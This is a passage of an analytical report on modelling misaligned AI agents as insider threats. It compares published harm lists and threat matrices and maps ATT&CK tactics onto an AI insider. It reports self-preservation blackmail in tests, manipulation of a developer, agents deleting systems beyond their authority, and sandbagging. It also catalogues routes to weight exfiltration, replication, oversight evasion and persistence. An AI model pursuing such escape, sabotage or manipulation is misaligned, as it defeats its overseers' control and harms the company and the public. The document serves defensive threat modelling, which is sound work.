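Greenblatt ranks an AI that stays hidden in the company's datacentre as more dangerous than one that escapes, because it could have more computing power and influence. An escaped AI has to find hardware, and would probably have far less of it than the leading companies, whose own models would soon outpace it. An AI hidden inside the company might use a large share of the company's processors (Greenblatt's example is 25%). If it could also alter any program the company runs, it would have de facto control of the company's core operations, and could ruin safety research and tamper with the training of later models.

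Rough numbers help to test the argument about computing power. Suppose a company has 100,000 GPUs, a rogue internal deployment uses a quarter of them for 30 days, and a stolen copy runs on 500 rented GPUs. The internal deployment gets 25,000 × 30 = 750,000 GPU-days, and the stolen copy would need 1,500 days, or about four years, to match that. If the internal deployment has only Shlegeris's ten GPUs for an hour, the stolen copy matches it in 72 seconds. The argument therefore holds for a large, lasting internal deployment, while a small or brief one matters mainly because it might lead to something larger.

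Nobody knows whether a large rogue deployment could last. Greenblatt calls the viability of rogue internal deployments "quite unclear" and expects severe ones to become plausible once AIs run most AI research on their own and staff have lost track of what they are doing. That condition is closer than it was in 2025, although AIs that write most of the code for human researchers are still some way from running the research.

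Weight theft is probably easier to detect than a rogue internal deployment. Shlegeris thinks a company could catch weights on their way out by limiting how much data may leave the datacentre, but an internal copy never crosses that boundary. The internal deployment is easier to end once staff discover it, because they know which building it is in and can shut down the whole site if they must, which they can't do for stolen copies on unknown servers.

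Greenblatt's ranking would also weaken if:

- Agents could do their work without direct access to model weights. Shlegeris doubts that rogue internal deployment would be much of a problem then.
- Attack turned out to be much easier than defence, so that even an AI with little hardware could do enormous harm.
- The escaped AI allied itself with a government that had plenty of hardware but no comparable model.

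The ranking becomes stronger if the weights are already public or in the hands of several thieves, because one more copy adds little.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 assessment, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the company would probably detect a persistent rogue internal deployment as it defines one, because an AI would have to do so much to meet the definition. He is unconvinced that Anthropic can reliably stop future self-exfiltration, and sees no reason to presume that the harm would be limited if its strongest model got out.

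Much of this disagreement is about likelihood, while Greenblatt's argument is mainly about severity. An analyst can account for both by listing large and small internal deployments as separate harms. Stolen weights probably fall between them in severity. METR's early 2026 assessment was about rogue deployment.

### Kinds of sabotage

Even without a rogue deployment, an AI can do a great deal of harm by deliberately doing its assigned work badly. Greenblatt distinguishes sabotage that makes the work fail from sabotage that aims at a particular result. The distinction affects what a company would find afterwards, because general failure looks like poor work, while a particular result may point to whoever gains from it.

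**Degraded safety research** can be diffuse or targeted. In the diffuse form, an AI holds back effort across many projects, and the company gets dull ideas and inconclusive experiments, as it would from a mediocre researcher. In the targeted form, the AI spoils one important study, perhaps one that would have exposed a flaw in its own training. Mowshowitz expects companies to catch conscious sandbagging over time, but is less confident about weak work that comes from something like a lack of motivation, which Mowshowitz thinks already happens to some extent. Greenblatt considers easily checked safety research the most important work to protect. Greenblatt envisions handing later research over to more capable, aligned AIs, a plan that fails if people wrongly believe those AIs are aligned.

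**Flawed code** includes back doors, which are hidden ways into a system. An AI can write a back door for another AI to use. If all instances share a goal, as Google DeepMind assumes in its planning, an agent might even leave an opening for a model that does not exist yet. A reviewer who found the opening might take it for an ordinary bug. Flaws in security software are particularly serious because, as Greenblatt notes, they make every other security failure more likely.

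**Corrupted training data** lets an AI influence its successors. Agents that prepare training data already have the access needed to corrupt it. The harm appears only after the company has trained a new model, perhaps months later and with no obvious connection to the agent responsible.

**Skewed decisions** result when people act on an AI's slanted analysis. For example, a company might release a model after reading altered test results, or a government might go to war. The AI never touches the system that directly causes the harm, and the person who decides may have followed every procedure.

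Experiments provide some evidence of these behaviours. In simulations published in July 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues observed leading models covertly changing code and mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened later. The scenarios were artificial, so the results show capability more than propensity.

### Influence over staff

An AI can also reach most of these harms through people. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, examine how an AI inside its developer might sway employees towards decisions that help the AI and harm the company. They describe three methods:

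- **Incentives** change what the employee stands to gain or lose. The AI might offer an ambitious researcher a future reward, or threaten to reveal something embarrassing.
- **Persuasion** changes the employee's beliefs or values through argument or emotional appeal. Someone who comes to believe that the AI deserves freedom could help it in entirely good faith.
- **Deception** creates a false belief, either with a lie or by leaving out evidence.

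The slow version may be the hardest to notice. An AI that works on safety research builds a good reputation by producing useful results, then asks for wider access to do more. Each request sounds reasonable. Eventually it asks for its own weights, saying it needs them to look for weaknesses. The outcomes Dassanayake and colleagues fear include stolen weights, wider permissions and a safety culture in which staff come to see precautions as obstacles.

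The first two of those outcomes already appear on the other lists, so influence over staff is mostly a route to harms the analyst has already counted. It still needs its own entry because it leaves different evidence. If an engineer copies the weights to an outside server at an AI's urging, the login records show only the engineer, and a weakened safety culture may leave no technical record.

Dassanayake and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of simulated scenarios where it faced replacement. They nevertheless judged that the models of 2025 probably could not sustain a manipulation campaign in the real world. Later, during the AISI tests, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The developer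 was a stranger outside the company. Colleagues who work with an agent every day have more reason to trust it, but also more chances to notice suspicious behavior.

Greenblatt ranks manipulation fourth and is not very worried about subtle manipulation that would slip past basic checks. Dassanayake and colleagues want companies to address manipulation explicitly whenever they argue that a model is safe for internal use. They differ partly because Greenblatt compares manipulation with an AI taking over a datacentre, while Dassanayake and colleagues ask only whether companies have neglected it.

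### What Anthropic and Apollo Research list

Anthropic publishes its own list of the ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. The latest full version is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August. Mowshowitz reproduces its eight pathways, which in plainer words are:

1. Holding back effort broadly on safety-relevant research.
2. Undermining particular pieces of that research.
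3. Planting back doors in code for future misaligned models.
4. Poisoning the training data of future models.
5. Self-exfiltration, followed by independent operation.
6. A persistent rogue internal deployment.
7. Undermining research at other well-resourced AI developers.
8. Undermining decisions in major governments.

The first six closely match the harms that Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe. The last two extend the list to organisations that use Anthropic's models, where the AI would be an insider at another company or a ministry. Anthropic assesses irreversible threats separately from reversible ones. According to Mowshowitz's commentary, the irreversible ones are self-exfiltration and persistent rogue internal deployment. Greenblatt separates these two in his ranking, but for Anthropic, both may be discovered too late.

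A pilot report by Anthropic (2025) also listed leaks that sabotage the developer, which the 2026 lists omit. It found strong reassurance against harms that need long, reliable and undetected execution, but less against harms from one-off actions. This fits the arithmetic of 10 and 1,000 steps.

Anthropic's rating of the risk has changed more than the list of harms. In August it raised its estimate from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The November documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 updated the August assessment and kept the rating at "low". Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with that rating in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

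Anthropic also claims that its "threat modeling is sufficient", and Mowshowitz disputes this on two grounds. First, the pathways cover intentional harm but leave out harm that an AI causes incidentally while pursuing something else. Mowshowitz considers most of the damage around the Hugging Face attack incidental, including accidental corruption of OpenAI's training process. Second, Anthropic wrote the list itself and then explained why each of the eight pathways was unlikely or manageable, so its success on those eight reveals little about a ninth that nobody thought of. That success would be stronger evidence if someone else had chosen the pathways after Anthropic had built its defences.

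Outside scrutiny has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

Stix and colleagues, writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, concentrate on two scenarios. In one, a company unknowingly uses a scheming AI to automate its research, perhaps in place of its safety researchers, and the AI gathers access and resources as it works. This combines sabotage with something close to a rogue deployment. In the other, automated research inside one company speeds up so much that the company gains enormous power without outsiders noticing, harming democratic institutions. That harm does not require a misaligned AI, since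 obedient models could give the company's leaders the same power. Stix and colleagues exclude many other threats, including misuse and other forms of misalignment.

All four lists in the table include some threat to safety research and some way for an AI to gain unsupervised resources. They differ most on harms that involve people outside the company. None lists incidental harm as a separate category, although the incidents of 2026 include real examples of it. "Partly" marks a harm that a source mentions only as an example or as part of a larger category.

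| Harm | Shlegeris, 2024 | Greenblatt, 2025 | Stix and colleagues, 2025 | Anthropic, August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rogue internal deployment | Yes | Yes, ranked first | Partly: AI gathers resources unseen | Yes |
| Stolen weights or self-exfiltration | Yes | Yes, ranked third | Not a core scenario | Yes |
| Degraded safety research | Yes | Yes, ranked second | Yes | Yes, diffuse and targeted |
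| Flawed code | No | Partly: sabotaged security work | No | Yes, as back doors |
| Corrupted training data | Partly: a possible exception | Partly: sabotaged successors | No | Yes |
| Skewed government decisions | Partly: intelligence analysis | Partly: military and strategic work | No | Yes |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | No | No | No | Yes |
| Influence over staff | No | Yes, ranked fourth | No | No separate pathway |
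| Leaked company secrets | No | Partly: a less central case | No | No, but in the 2025 pilot |
| Hacking of outside organisations | No | Yes, ranked last | No | No separate pathway |
| Power for the company's leaders | Partly: unauthorised use | Outside its scope | Yes | No |
| Incidental harm | Partly: careless staff | No | No | No |

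## Choosing a matrix to work from

Once the harms are listed, the analyst needs a matrix in which to place the actions that could lead to them. Several exist, and they differ mainly in the role AI plays in them. Suppose a company's customer database is leaked. The AI was the target if an outsider tricked the company's AI support agent into handing over the data, a tool if the outsider had a chatbot write the program that stole it, and the actor if the agent sent it out without being told to.

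MITRE did not build either of its two main matrices for cases where an AI insider is the threat actor. An AI can also have more than one role in the same attack, as in a prompt injection, where an outsider attacks the AI and then uses it as a tool.

### ATT&CK and AI as a tool

ATT&CK assumes a human attacker, but little of its wording depends on that. An AI agent, like a person, can steal data or gain higher permissions. MITRE has started to add cases of attackers using AI. According to its release notes, version 20 includes AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

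Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) tested how well ATT&CK describes such attacks, using 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. All 13,873 recorded actions fitted existing ATT&CK categories. This is weaker evidence of ATT&CK's coverage than it seems, because the study included only accounts whose activity was known in enough detail to map onto ATT&CK.

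Guru and colleagues also found that ATT&CK has no identifier for an AI model linking the stages of an attack together and deciding what to do next. The attacker with the highest risk score, a group that ran an espionage campaign in 2025, stood out because it had Anthropic's model Claude do this. The group used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had comparable profiles, and several low-risk ones used more than 30 techniques. The risk score partly measures how much the model contributed, so a highly automated attack would score high almost by construction. Guru and colleagues propose new categories that cut across the existing columns, and they report that Anthropic is discussing changes with MITRE.

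A category for autonomous action would help an analyst less with an AI insider, since it would apply to nearly every row. The analyst would learn more from a record of which instance acted and whether a human or another AI had told it to.

### MITRE ATLAS and AI as a target

MITRE's second matrix, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), covers threats "targeting AI-enabled systems" (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). A project with 16 organisations, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, has helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and agents were a main focus. Cunningham and Dotter treat agents mainly as a new opening for attackers.

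The July 2026 data file for MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists 16 tactics. Fourteen match ATT&CK's own tactics, except that ATLAS has a single Defense Evasion tactic where ATT&CK now has Stealth and Defense Impairment. The other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access means getting a way to use or inspect a model, and AI Attack Staging means preparing an attack on one.

Older descriptions of ATLAS may leave out two of these tactics, because MITRE added Command and Control in April 2024 and Lateral Movement in October 2025. The matrix treats an AI agent as something for an attacker to capture. For example, the Lateral Movement entry notes that AI agents may be valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

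ATLAS is still useful for planning against an AI insider, because the insider may attack other models. MITRE's description of Persistence includes leaving behind poisoned training data or manipulated models, which is close to an agent corrupting its successors. Defense Evasion in ATLAS means avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, such as a model that a company uses to monitor its agents. The description of Impact covers business processes that appear normal but serve the attacker's goals, as a slanted safety study would. An analyst can use all three tactics by reading "the adversary" as an AI.

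### The Loss of Control Threat Matrix

*A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI*, a 2026 post by a cybersecurity practitioner, treats a rogue AI agent as an insider threat. It borrows ATT&CK's structure to describe how the agent might come to run copies of itself on computers that nobody monitors. The matrix has 6 tactics and 25 techniques.

| Tactic | What the agent is trying to do | Techniques, by capability label |
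| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery | Learn about itself, its surroundings and its oversight | **Full:** environment enumeration via shell; secrets and credential discovery. **Partial:** situational awareness; tool and permission enumeration |
| Defence Evasion | Get past logs, safety filters or human oversight | **Partial:** oversight evasion; human manipulation; sandbagging; control and containment evasion |
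| Resource Acquisition | Obtain money, computing power, information or human help | **Full:** organisational knowledge collection. **Partial:** funds acquisition; human assistance recruitment; compromised compute acquisition |
| Exfiltration | Copy its weights or valuable data outside | **Full:** organisational data exfiltration. **Partial:** model weight exfiltration |
| Replication | Run independently on new machines | **Partial:** replication onto compute; host propagation; subagent deployment. **Theoretical:** recursive replication |
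| Persistence | Keep running despite attempts to stop it | **Partial:** shutdown resistance; command and control. **Theoretical:** automated capability improvement. **Proposed:** dormant failover replicas; heterogeneous hardware adaptation; cell-structured agent topology; active defence operations |

Every technique has a record with the same fields. The one for model weight exfiltration, shortened, looks like this:

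- **Tactic:** Exfiltration.
- **Technique:** the agent copies its own weights to storage or servers that its operator does not control.
- **Capability level:** partial.
- **Capability status:** models can do this under simple security but struggle against layered defences.
- **Evidence:** two research papers, one of them on RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests of whether models can copy themselves.
- **Mitigations:** stronger protection for weights, encryption, limits on outbound traffic, and alerts on large transfers.

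The capability fields and the evidence take the place of ATT&CK's lists of known attackers, because there are few to list.

The matrix rests on three assumptions about the agent. First, the agent is misaligned enough to pursue goals that conflict with its developer's intent; how it became misaligned is out of scope. Second, it has no fixed set of permissions, tools or network connections, so a technique applies only if the agent has the access needed to use it. Third, it is intelligent enough to carry out the techniques, with abilities at or beyond those of the best current models. The matrix is deliberately vague about the developer's security so that it can cover anything from basic protection to defences against hostile states.

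These choices make the matrix widely applicable, but a company using it has to remove the techniques its agents lack the access to carry out and decide how many instances might act together.

The tactics run roughly in order of escalation, though the author allows them to overlap. The one strict ordering is that an agent whose weights are not public has to get them out before it can run copies elsewhere, so preventing weight theft also prevents replication outside the company. The author concludes that developers can handle the early tactics themselves but will need cloud providers' help with the later ones, because only the providers can see which customers' machines are running a stolen model.

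That conclusion is right for an external rogue deployment. Greenblatt's top-ranked threat is an internal rogue deployment, which never leaves the developer's datacentre. The matrix includes advice to check internal networks for unauthorised models, but has no separate technique for this threat. It also has no Impact column and no entry for flawed code, corrupted training data or spoiled safety research. The nearest entry is sandbagging, defined as underperformance on capability tests. An analyst who relied on this matrix alone would miss most of Anthropic's eight pathways.

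### What the capability labels say about the evidence

| Label | Meaning | Techniques | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | Agents have completed the technique from start to finish | 4 | 16% |
| Partial | Agents have performed part of it | 15 | 60% |
| Theoretical | Published research raises it as a possibility | 2 | 8% |
| Proposed | The matrix's author raises it as a possibility | 4 | 16% |

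Agents appear to have done at least part of 19 of the 25 techniques. But the author warns that most of the evidence comes from controlled tests, and that researchers had often told the agent to do the thing they were measuring. The labels are therefore much better evidence of capability than of propensity.

The four "full" labels have the same problem, even though they all rest on a real attack. This is the espionage campaign that Guru and colleagues discuss and that Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes. Anthropic believes a Chinese state body sponsored the attackers, who targeted about thirty organisations. They tricked Claude into helping, partly by telling it that it worked for a legitimate security firm. Claude then did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each hacking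 campaign.

The matrix describes the data theft in this campaign as happening "without human oversight", which exaggerates the lack of oversight, and cites the campaign as a real example of an insider threat. But Claude was working for outsiders and, as far as Anthropic reports, following their instructions. The case is good evidence that a model can find passwords, sort stolen documents and send them out, but it provides almost no evidence about misaligned goals.

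The "partial" label covers a wide range. Command and Control is rated "partial" despite what the author calls "near-zero success" at building a robust version, while recursive replication, with test scores near 0%, is rated "theoretical". A stricter analyst might also rate Command and Control "theoretical", which would leave 14 partial and 3 theoretical.

Two sources also account for much of the evidence, supporting 13 of the 25 techniques. RepliBench supports eight and is the only source for four of those, while the espionage campaign supports the other five. If RepliBench's results no longer hold for current models, the eight techniques it supports need to be reviewed.

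Evidence is weakest for the stages that the author considers most dangerous. Persistence has seven techniques, more than any other tactic, but none is labelled "full", and it contains all four of the matrix's "proposed" techniques. Three of those four have no evidence, and the fourth cites research on how groups of agents fail, which if anything counts against it.

The author acknowledges most of this in the post, describing the matrix as not exhaustive and inviting corrections. The author also explains that they have led cybersecurity at a growing company but have no formal background in AI safety, and recommends retesting the capability levels with every major model release, since many of the evaluations were already a year or more old.

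### ATX-1 and failures without malice

AEGIS Initiative's *ATX-1* (2026) also treats the AI as the actor but doesn't assume malice. Its central example is an agent that can delete emails and does so without permission, though nobody has attacked it and it has no hostile plan. AEGIS Initiative attributes the problem to the gap between capability (what an agent's tools let it do) and authority (what someone entitled to decide has allowed).

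Version 2.2.0 of ATX-1, from April 2026, has 10 tactics and 29 techniques. Unlike ATT&CK, where a tactic is an attacker's aim, ATX-1 uses the word for a class of failure, such as exceeding one's authority, using disproportionate means, disclosing information to the wrong person or reporting an unfinished task as complete.

This makes some events much easier to code. When the Amazon agent deleted a live environment to fix a routine bug, it caused the kind of interruption that ATT&CK lists under Impact, but it was not trying to interrupt anything. In ATX-1, the deletion fits Disproportionate Execution, and the analyst does not have to guess at a motive. ATX-1 is therefore a good source of entries for incidental harm.

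The same choice also has a drawback. If an agent searches for a file, copies it and then reports falsely on what it did, an analyst can use ATX-1 to record the disclosure and the false report, but not the aim that might connect them. AEGIS Initiative does suggest looking for combinations of techniques, but an analyst who suspects a plan also needs a way to record what the plan might be.

The document states that there is no external adversary, yet several of its techniques involve someone deceiving the agent, for example by impersonating a person in authority. Under the US agencies' definition, such an event would probably not be a control incident. The technique counts are also inconsistent. One passage attributes 20 techniques to a two-week study of live agents and 4 to later testing, which leaves 5 unexplained, while another attributes 25 to the study. AEGIS Initiative maps the techniques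 to safeguards in its own governance protocol, so a company should consider other remedies too.

### Observed attacks and conjectured ones

A security team might reasonably object that a matrix for rogue AI is largely conjecture, whereas a defender who blocks a technique in ATT&CK knows that someone has used it or is likely to. Teams have limited time, and a table can make a guess look as solid as a finding. This concern applies most to the Loss of Control matrix, though AEGIS Initiative accepts a new technique only if someone has observed the behaviour, in a controlled setting or in real use.

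However, MITRE's FiGHT matrix for 5G mobile networks, which derives from ATT&CK, combines "theoretical, lab-proven, and real-world observed techniques" (Radle, Arnoth and colleagues, 2023). Dark Reading reported that most of its techniques were theoretical or proofs of concept at launch. Operators were building 5G networks at the time and could not wait for a long history of attacks on them.

In September 2025, MITRE began giving each ATLAS technique one of three maturity labels. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a security exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Users can filter the matrix by label, so a team that distrusts laboratory results can hide the techniques labeled "feasible".

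There is also a practical reason to add techniques before an incident. Defenders against ordinary hacking can learn from the first victims, but some of the harms on the analyst's list are too serious to allow even once. Waiting for an incident would mean adding the most important techniques too late.

These replies justify including clearly labeled conjecture, but they don't make any particular conjecture more likely. The comparison with 5G is also imperfect, because everyone already knew that criminals and spies wanted to break into telephone networks and only didn't know which methods would work. With an AI insider, both the method and the motive may be conjecture, and the Loss of Control matrix has a label only for conjectural methods. A simple fix would be to add a field for who chose the agent's goal. This would also separate the espionage campaign from the attack on Hugging Face, where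 nobody had told the agents to break in.

### Extending ATT&CK or starting afresh

The main argument for extending ATT&CK is that security teams already use it. They write detection rules and response plans around its technique identifiers, as AEGIS Initiative points out. If an agent steals a password, an existing alert for password theft may catch it, and the person on duty will know what the alert means. Google DeepMind took this route in June 2026 with TRAIT&R, which The Stack describes as an extension of the ATT&CK approach to rogue AI agents.

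The AEGIS Initiative designed the identifiers in its ATX-1 matrix to work with existing security tools, but ATT&CK already uses some of them for other techniques. T1003 means copying passwords out of an operating system in ATT&CK, but sending mass messages under a false claim of authority in ATX-1. A tool that loaded both matrices without adding a prefix to the identifiers could send the wrong alert.

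An extension also has to be updated when its parent matrix changes. ATLAS and the Loss of Control matrix both still have the single Defense Evasion tactic that ATT&CK split in two in April 2026. Guru and colleagues used version 18 of ATT&CK, from before the split, and found Defense Evasion in 84.4% of the accounts they studied. Dividing that figure between the two new tactics would require going back to the individual techniques.

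Building a taxonomy from scratch avoids these problems and allows it to start from the harm. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) traces how a company could lose control of an AI that it uses to automate its own research. It assumes that the AI is already doing this work and is highly capable, misaligned and inclined to scheme, but not that it acts perfectly or goes undetected. It includes only pathways in which the AI itself carries out the actions, so it would exclude cases where the AI persuades an employee to act for it. One of Apollo Research's main concerns is that a misaligned AI could pass its misalignment on to its successors. Someone working from ATT&CK's columns would be unlikely to think of this, since it doesn't require an intruder to break in or anything to leave the company.

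| Matrix or map | Part played by AI | What its categories describe | Main gap for an AI insider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ATT&CK | Attacker's tool, in recent entries | Attackers' aims | Sabotage through assigned work; coordination among instances |
| ATLAS | Mostly the target | Attackers' aims, applied to AI systems | An agent acting on its own goal |
| Loss of Control matrix | Actor, misaligned | A rogue agent's aims, up to replication | Sabotage; internal rogue deployment |
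| ATX-1 | Actor, without malice | Kinds of failure | Plans and motives |
| Apollo Research's threat map | Actor, scheming | Pathways to loss of control | Uses outside AI research; harm through people |

Extending ATT&CK is probably the better choice for a company that already has a security team. The team can keep its existing columns and rules, and add entries under its own prefix so that identifiers do not clash. It can borrow entries for attacks on other models from ATLAS, for replication from the Loss of Control matrix, and for accidents from ATX-1. Each borrowed entry should keep a label showing what evidence supports it. A research group that mainly wants to understand how sabotage could unfold has less use for detection rules, so it would lose little by starting from a map like Apollo Research's.

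Sabotage through assigned work will need new entries whichever matrix the company extends, and it may leave nothing for an intrusion alert to find.

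## Sorting an AI agent's actions into the ATT&CK tactics

A company that extends ATT&CK still has to decide which of the fifteen tactics apply to an agent that already works there. The use of AI alone changes the tactics little. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a 1 December bulletin, covers attack programs in which AI agents automate parts of a break-in. CISA had responded to numerous such incidents in the United States by November. It concluded that the programs let attackers work faster and reach more targets, but do not change their tactics. Those attackers were people breaking in from outside, while an AI insider's tactics change mainly because the agent starts inside the company and may have thousands of copies.

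The analyst also needs to know where to look for each tactic. ATT&CK names the kinds of record that can reveal a technique, such as File Access or Scheduled Job Creation, and version 20 lists 106 of them for company networks. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Identifying and Mitigating Threats* warns that ATT&CK's data sources were validated for external attackers. The Center, a MITRE research group backed by companies such as Microsoft, expects most of them to work for insiders too, with some additions. For an AI agent, the obvious additions are its instructions, its transcript and the company's records of who may use how much computing power.

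The definitions of Stealth and Defense Impairment, the two tactics that concern hiding from defenders, apply unchanged to an AI insider. The table covers the other thirteen tactics.

| Tactic | For an AI insider | Where to look first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance | Mostly becomes Discovery | Searches of internal documents |
| Resource Development | Stays if the agent needs more than it has | Requests for computing power, new accounts, cloud bills |
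| Initial Access | Drops out, unless the agent attacks another organisation | Outbound connections |
| Execution | Changes, because running code is the agent's job | Process Creation, compared with the task |
| Persistence | Changes, because a plan may need to survive more than access does | Scheduled Job Creation; notes that later instances read |
| Privilege Escalation | Stays | User Account Modification; requests and approvals |
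| Credential Access | Stays | File Access, then User Account Authentication |
| Discovery | Stays, but looks like ordinary work | Cloud Service Enumeration |
| Lateral Movement | Changes, and may be unnecessary | Logon Session Creation; messages between agents |
| Collection | Stays, but looks like ordinary work | File Access, compared with the task |
| Command and Control | Changes into coordination between instances | Shared files and message boards |
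| Exfiltration | Stays | Network Traffic Flow and Network Traffic Content |
| Impact | Stays for visible damage, fits poor work badly | File Deletion, Process Termination; reviews of the work |

### Whether an internal agent skips the first three tactics

Reconnaissance, Resource Development and Initial Access cover what an outside attacker does to get in. Bollinger and colleagues claim that a misaligned AI working inside an organisation bypasses all three, because its actions are already authorised. The claim applies to one of their two threat models, in which an institution such as a defence ministry gives an agent access to powerful systems and the agent misuses or mishandles that access.

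Initial Access does not apply to an agent acting inside the company that deployed it, because the company gave it an account. A human intruder has to get past a login page or trick someone into opening a file, and the company can watch for failed attempts. The tactic applies to the agent only if it attacks somebody else, as in the Hugging Face intrusion, where the agents were outsiders.

Most of what ATT&CK calls Reconnaissance when a human intruder does it becomes Discovery when an AI agent does it from inside the target. The intruder studies the target from a distance, for instance by collecting staff names or finding out which software the company runs, whereas the agent can look up the same facts from inside. Human insiders also have to look for things. G-Research's *InsiderMatrix v1.1* (2021), a matrix of human insiders' acts, includes a stage called "Search/Reconnaissance". According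 to G-Research's *Introducing the Insider Attack Matrix*, the project considered some 50 well-documented incidents, although the matrix also takes a few warning signs from the comedy film *Office Space*.

The claim fails for Resource Development. CISA, repeating ATT&CK's wording, describes this tactic as creating, buying or stealing resources that can support an attack, including infrastructure, accounts and capabilities. An agent's job gives it some of these resources, but perhaps not enough for an attack. For example, an agent with an hour of computing time cannot run a copy of a large model for a month.

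Bollinger and colleagues' other threat model begins with an agent inside an AI company's research systems. The agent obtains extra computing power over several weeks and later runs copies of itself elsewhere. Their table of detectable behaviours lists unusual calls to cloud providers and financial services under Resource Development. The scenario is hypothetical, so it is not evidence that agents do this, but it does mean that the claim cannot hold for internal agents in general.

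The claim does hold when the agent's existing access is enough to do the harm, because the agent then doesn't need to acquire anything. An agent that already controls a ministry's supply deliveries can send them to the wrong place without a new account or another processor. A rogue deployment, however, needs machines to run on.

Evidence from human cases is consistent with the narrower version. *MITRE partners build insider threat knowledge base*, a press report on the Center's collection of insider cases, lists the finding that insiders routinely use privileged access they already have. The report also names all 14 tactics in ATT&CK at the time, including the three in dispute, but it doesn't say that investigators saw each of them in a real case.

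When an insider does acquire resources, the company is better placed to notice than it is with an outside attacker. Guru and colleagues found that developing capabilities, which includes writing malware, was the most common family of techniques among the banned accounts they studied, used by 574 of 832 (69%). An outside attacker can do that work on machines the victim never sees. A coding agent inside the company would write its tools on the company's machines, and its requests for accounts and computing power would pass through the company's systems.

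### Execution and persistence

A human intruder has to find a way to run programs on someone else's machine, and an unfamiliar program there is a reason for an alert. A coding agent, however, runs programs all day. MITRE notes in ATLAS that attackers often pair Execution with techniques from all the other tactics, so an analyst would learn nothing from coding every command as Execution. It makes more sense to code Execution only when the program has no place in the agent's task. The log of new processes shows which programs ran, but the analyst needs the agent's instructions to judge whether they should have run.

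Persistence is the first of three tactics that fit an AI insider poorly. A human intruder needs it because the company may cut off access by restarting the machine or changing the stolen password. The usual evidence is a new scheduled job, service or account. An AI insider has less reason to create these, since the company maintains its account and starts new instances every day.

What the agent may lose is its memory when an instance ends. For an AI insider, then, persistence may mean the survival of a goal or plan while access is never in doubt. There are at least three places where a goal or plan could survive:

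- **The model's weights.** Every new instance has the goal from the start. Nobody has to store it or pass it on, so no log entry records it.
- **Stored notes.** Bollinger and colleagues mention databases and memory systems that carry information between instances. Records of who created or changed those files would show this.
- **A later model.** An agent could poison the training data, a method that ATLAS already lists under Persistence. The evidence would be in the history of the dataset.

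The distinction affects how the company should respond. Ending every session and changing every password would remove many human intruders, but a goal in the weights would return with the next instance. An investigator could give the same task to several fresh instances, half with the stored notes and half without. If only the instances with notes misbehave, the notes probably carried the plan, and deleting them may be enough. If both groups misbehave, the cause is more likely the weights or the task itself, and the company may have to withdraw the model. The test needs more than one pair of runs because identical copies can behave differently.

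Working long hours should not by itself count as Persistence in ATT&CK. Bollinger and colleagues connect the tactic with continuous activity at a pace no human could keep up, such as a 56-hour burst of code changes. But an agent that works through the weekend has done nothing to protect its access, and a company that coded long hours as Persistence would soon fill that category with ordinary work. It would do better to keep two entries under Persistence, one for access that survives an interruption and one for a plan that survives the end of an instance.

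### Privilege escalation and credential access

An outside attacker often starts with an ordinary employee's account and needs more permissions to get further. MITRE's examples of higher access in ATLAS range from full control of a machine to an account that is allowed to perform one specific function. Even small increases in access matter a great deal for an AI insider. For example, an agent that could only read a training dataset can influence what the next model learns once a single changed setting lets it edit the data.

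Researchers have seen a version of this in tests. Pistillo and colleagues use the term "covert privilege escalation" for a model's attempt to gain access to a restricted tool without telling anyone. They list it separately from harms such as leaks and sabotage because it mainly increases the damage the model could do afterwards.

Permissions that somebody approved are harder to code. Suppose an agent asks for write access to a dataset and a manager agrees. If the request was honest, this is routine administration, and the analyst should leave it out. If the agent gave a false reason, the analyst should code the request as privilege escalation, even though the resulting permission is valid. The account log looks the same in both cases, so the company also has to keep the request and the agent's transcript. The analyst can also compare the permission with the task. For example, an agent that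 maintains a website has no obvious need to edit training data, even if someone approved the access.

Credential Access changes the least of the major tactics when applied to an AI agent. A stolen login gives an agent the same advantages it gives a human attacker. It opens systems, attracts little attention because it is valid, and, according to MITRE's ATLAS, can also be used to create more accounts.

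Credential Access is hard to identify because agents come across passwords and access keys in the course of honest work. An agent fixing a program may have to open configuration files, which often contain such credentials. File Access records would show only that the agent opened the files. Stronger evidence comes later, when the authentication log shows an agent using a key it was never meant to have. An analyst could mark the file access as possible Credential Access and confirm it on seeing that unauthorized use. If one instance finds the key and another uses it, the analyst has to combine their transcripts to see both events.

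Companies may lose one source of warning that helps against human attackers. A researcher told Bollinger and colleagues in an interview that human attackers normally depend on others, for example by buying stolen credentials on criminal marketplaces. An AI that carries out the whole attack alone would not need to trade, so a company that watches those marketplaces for its own passwords would get no warning from them.

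### Discovery and lateral movement

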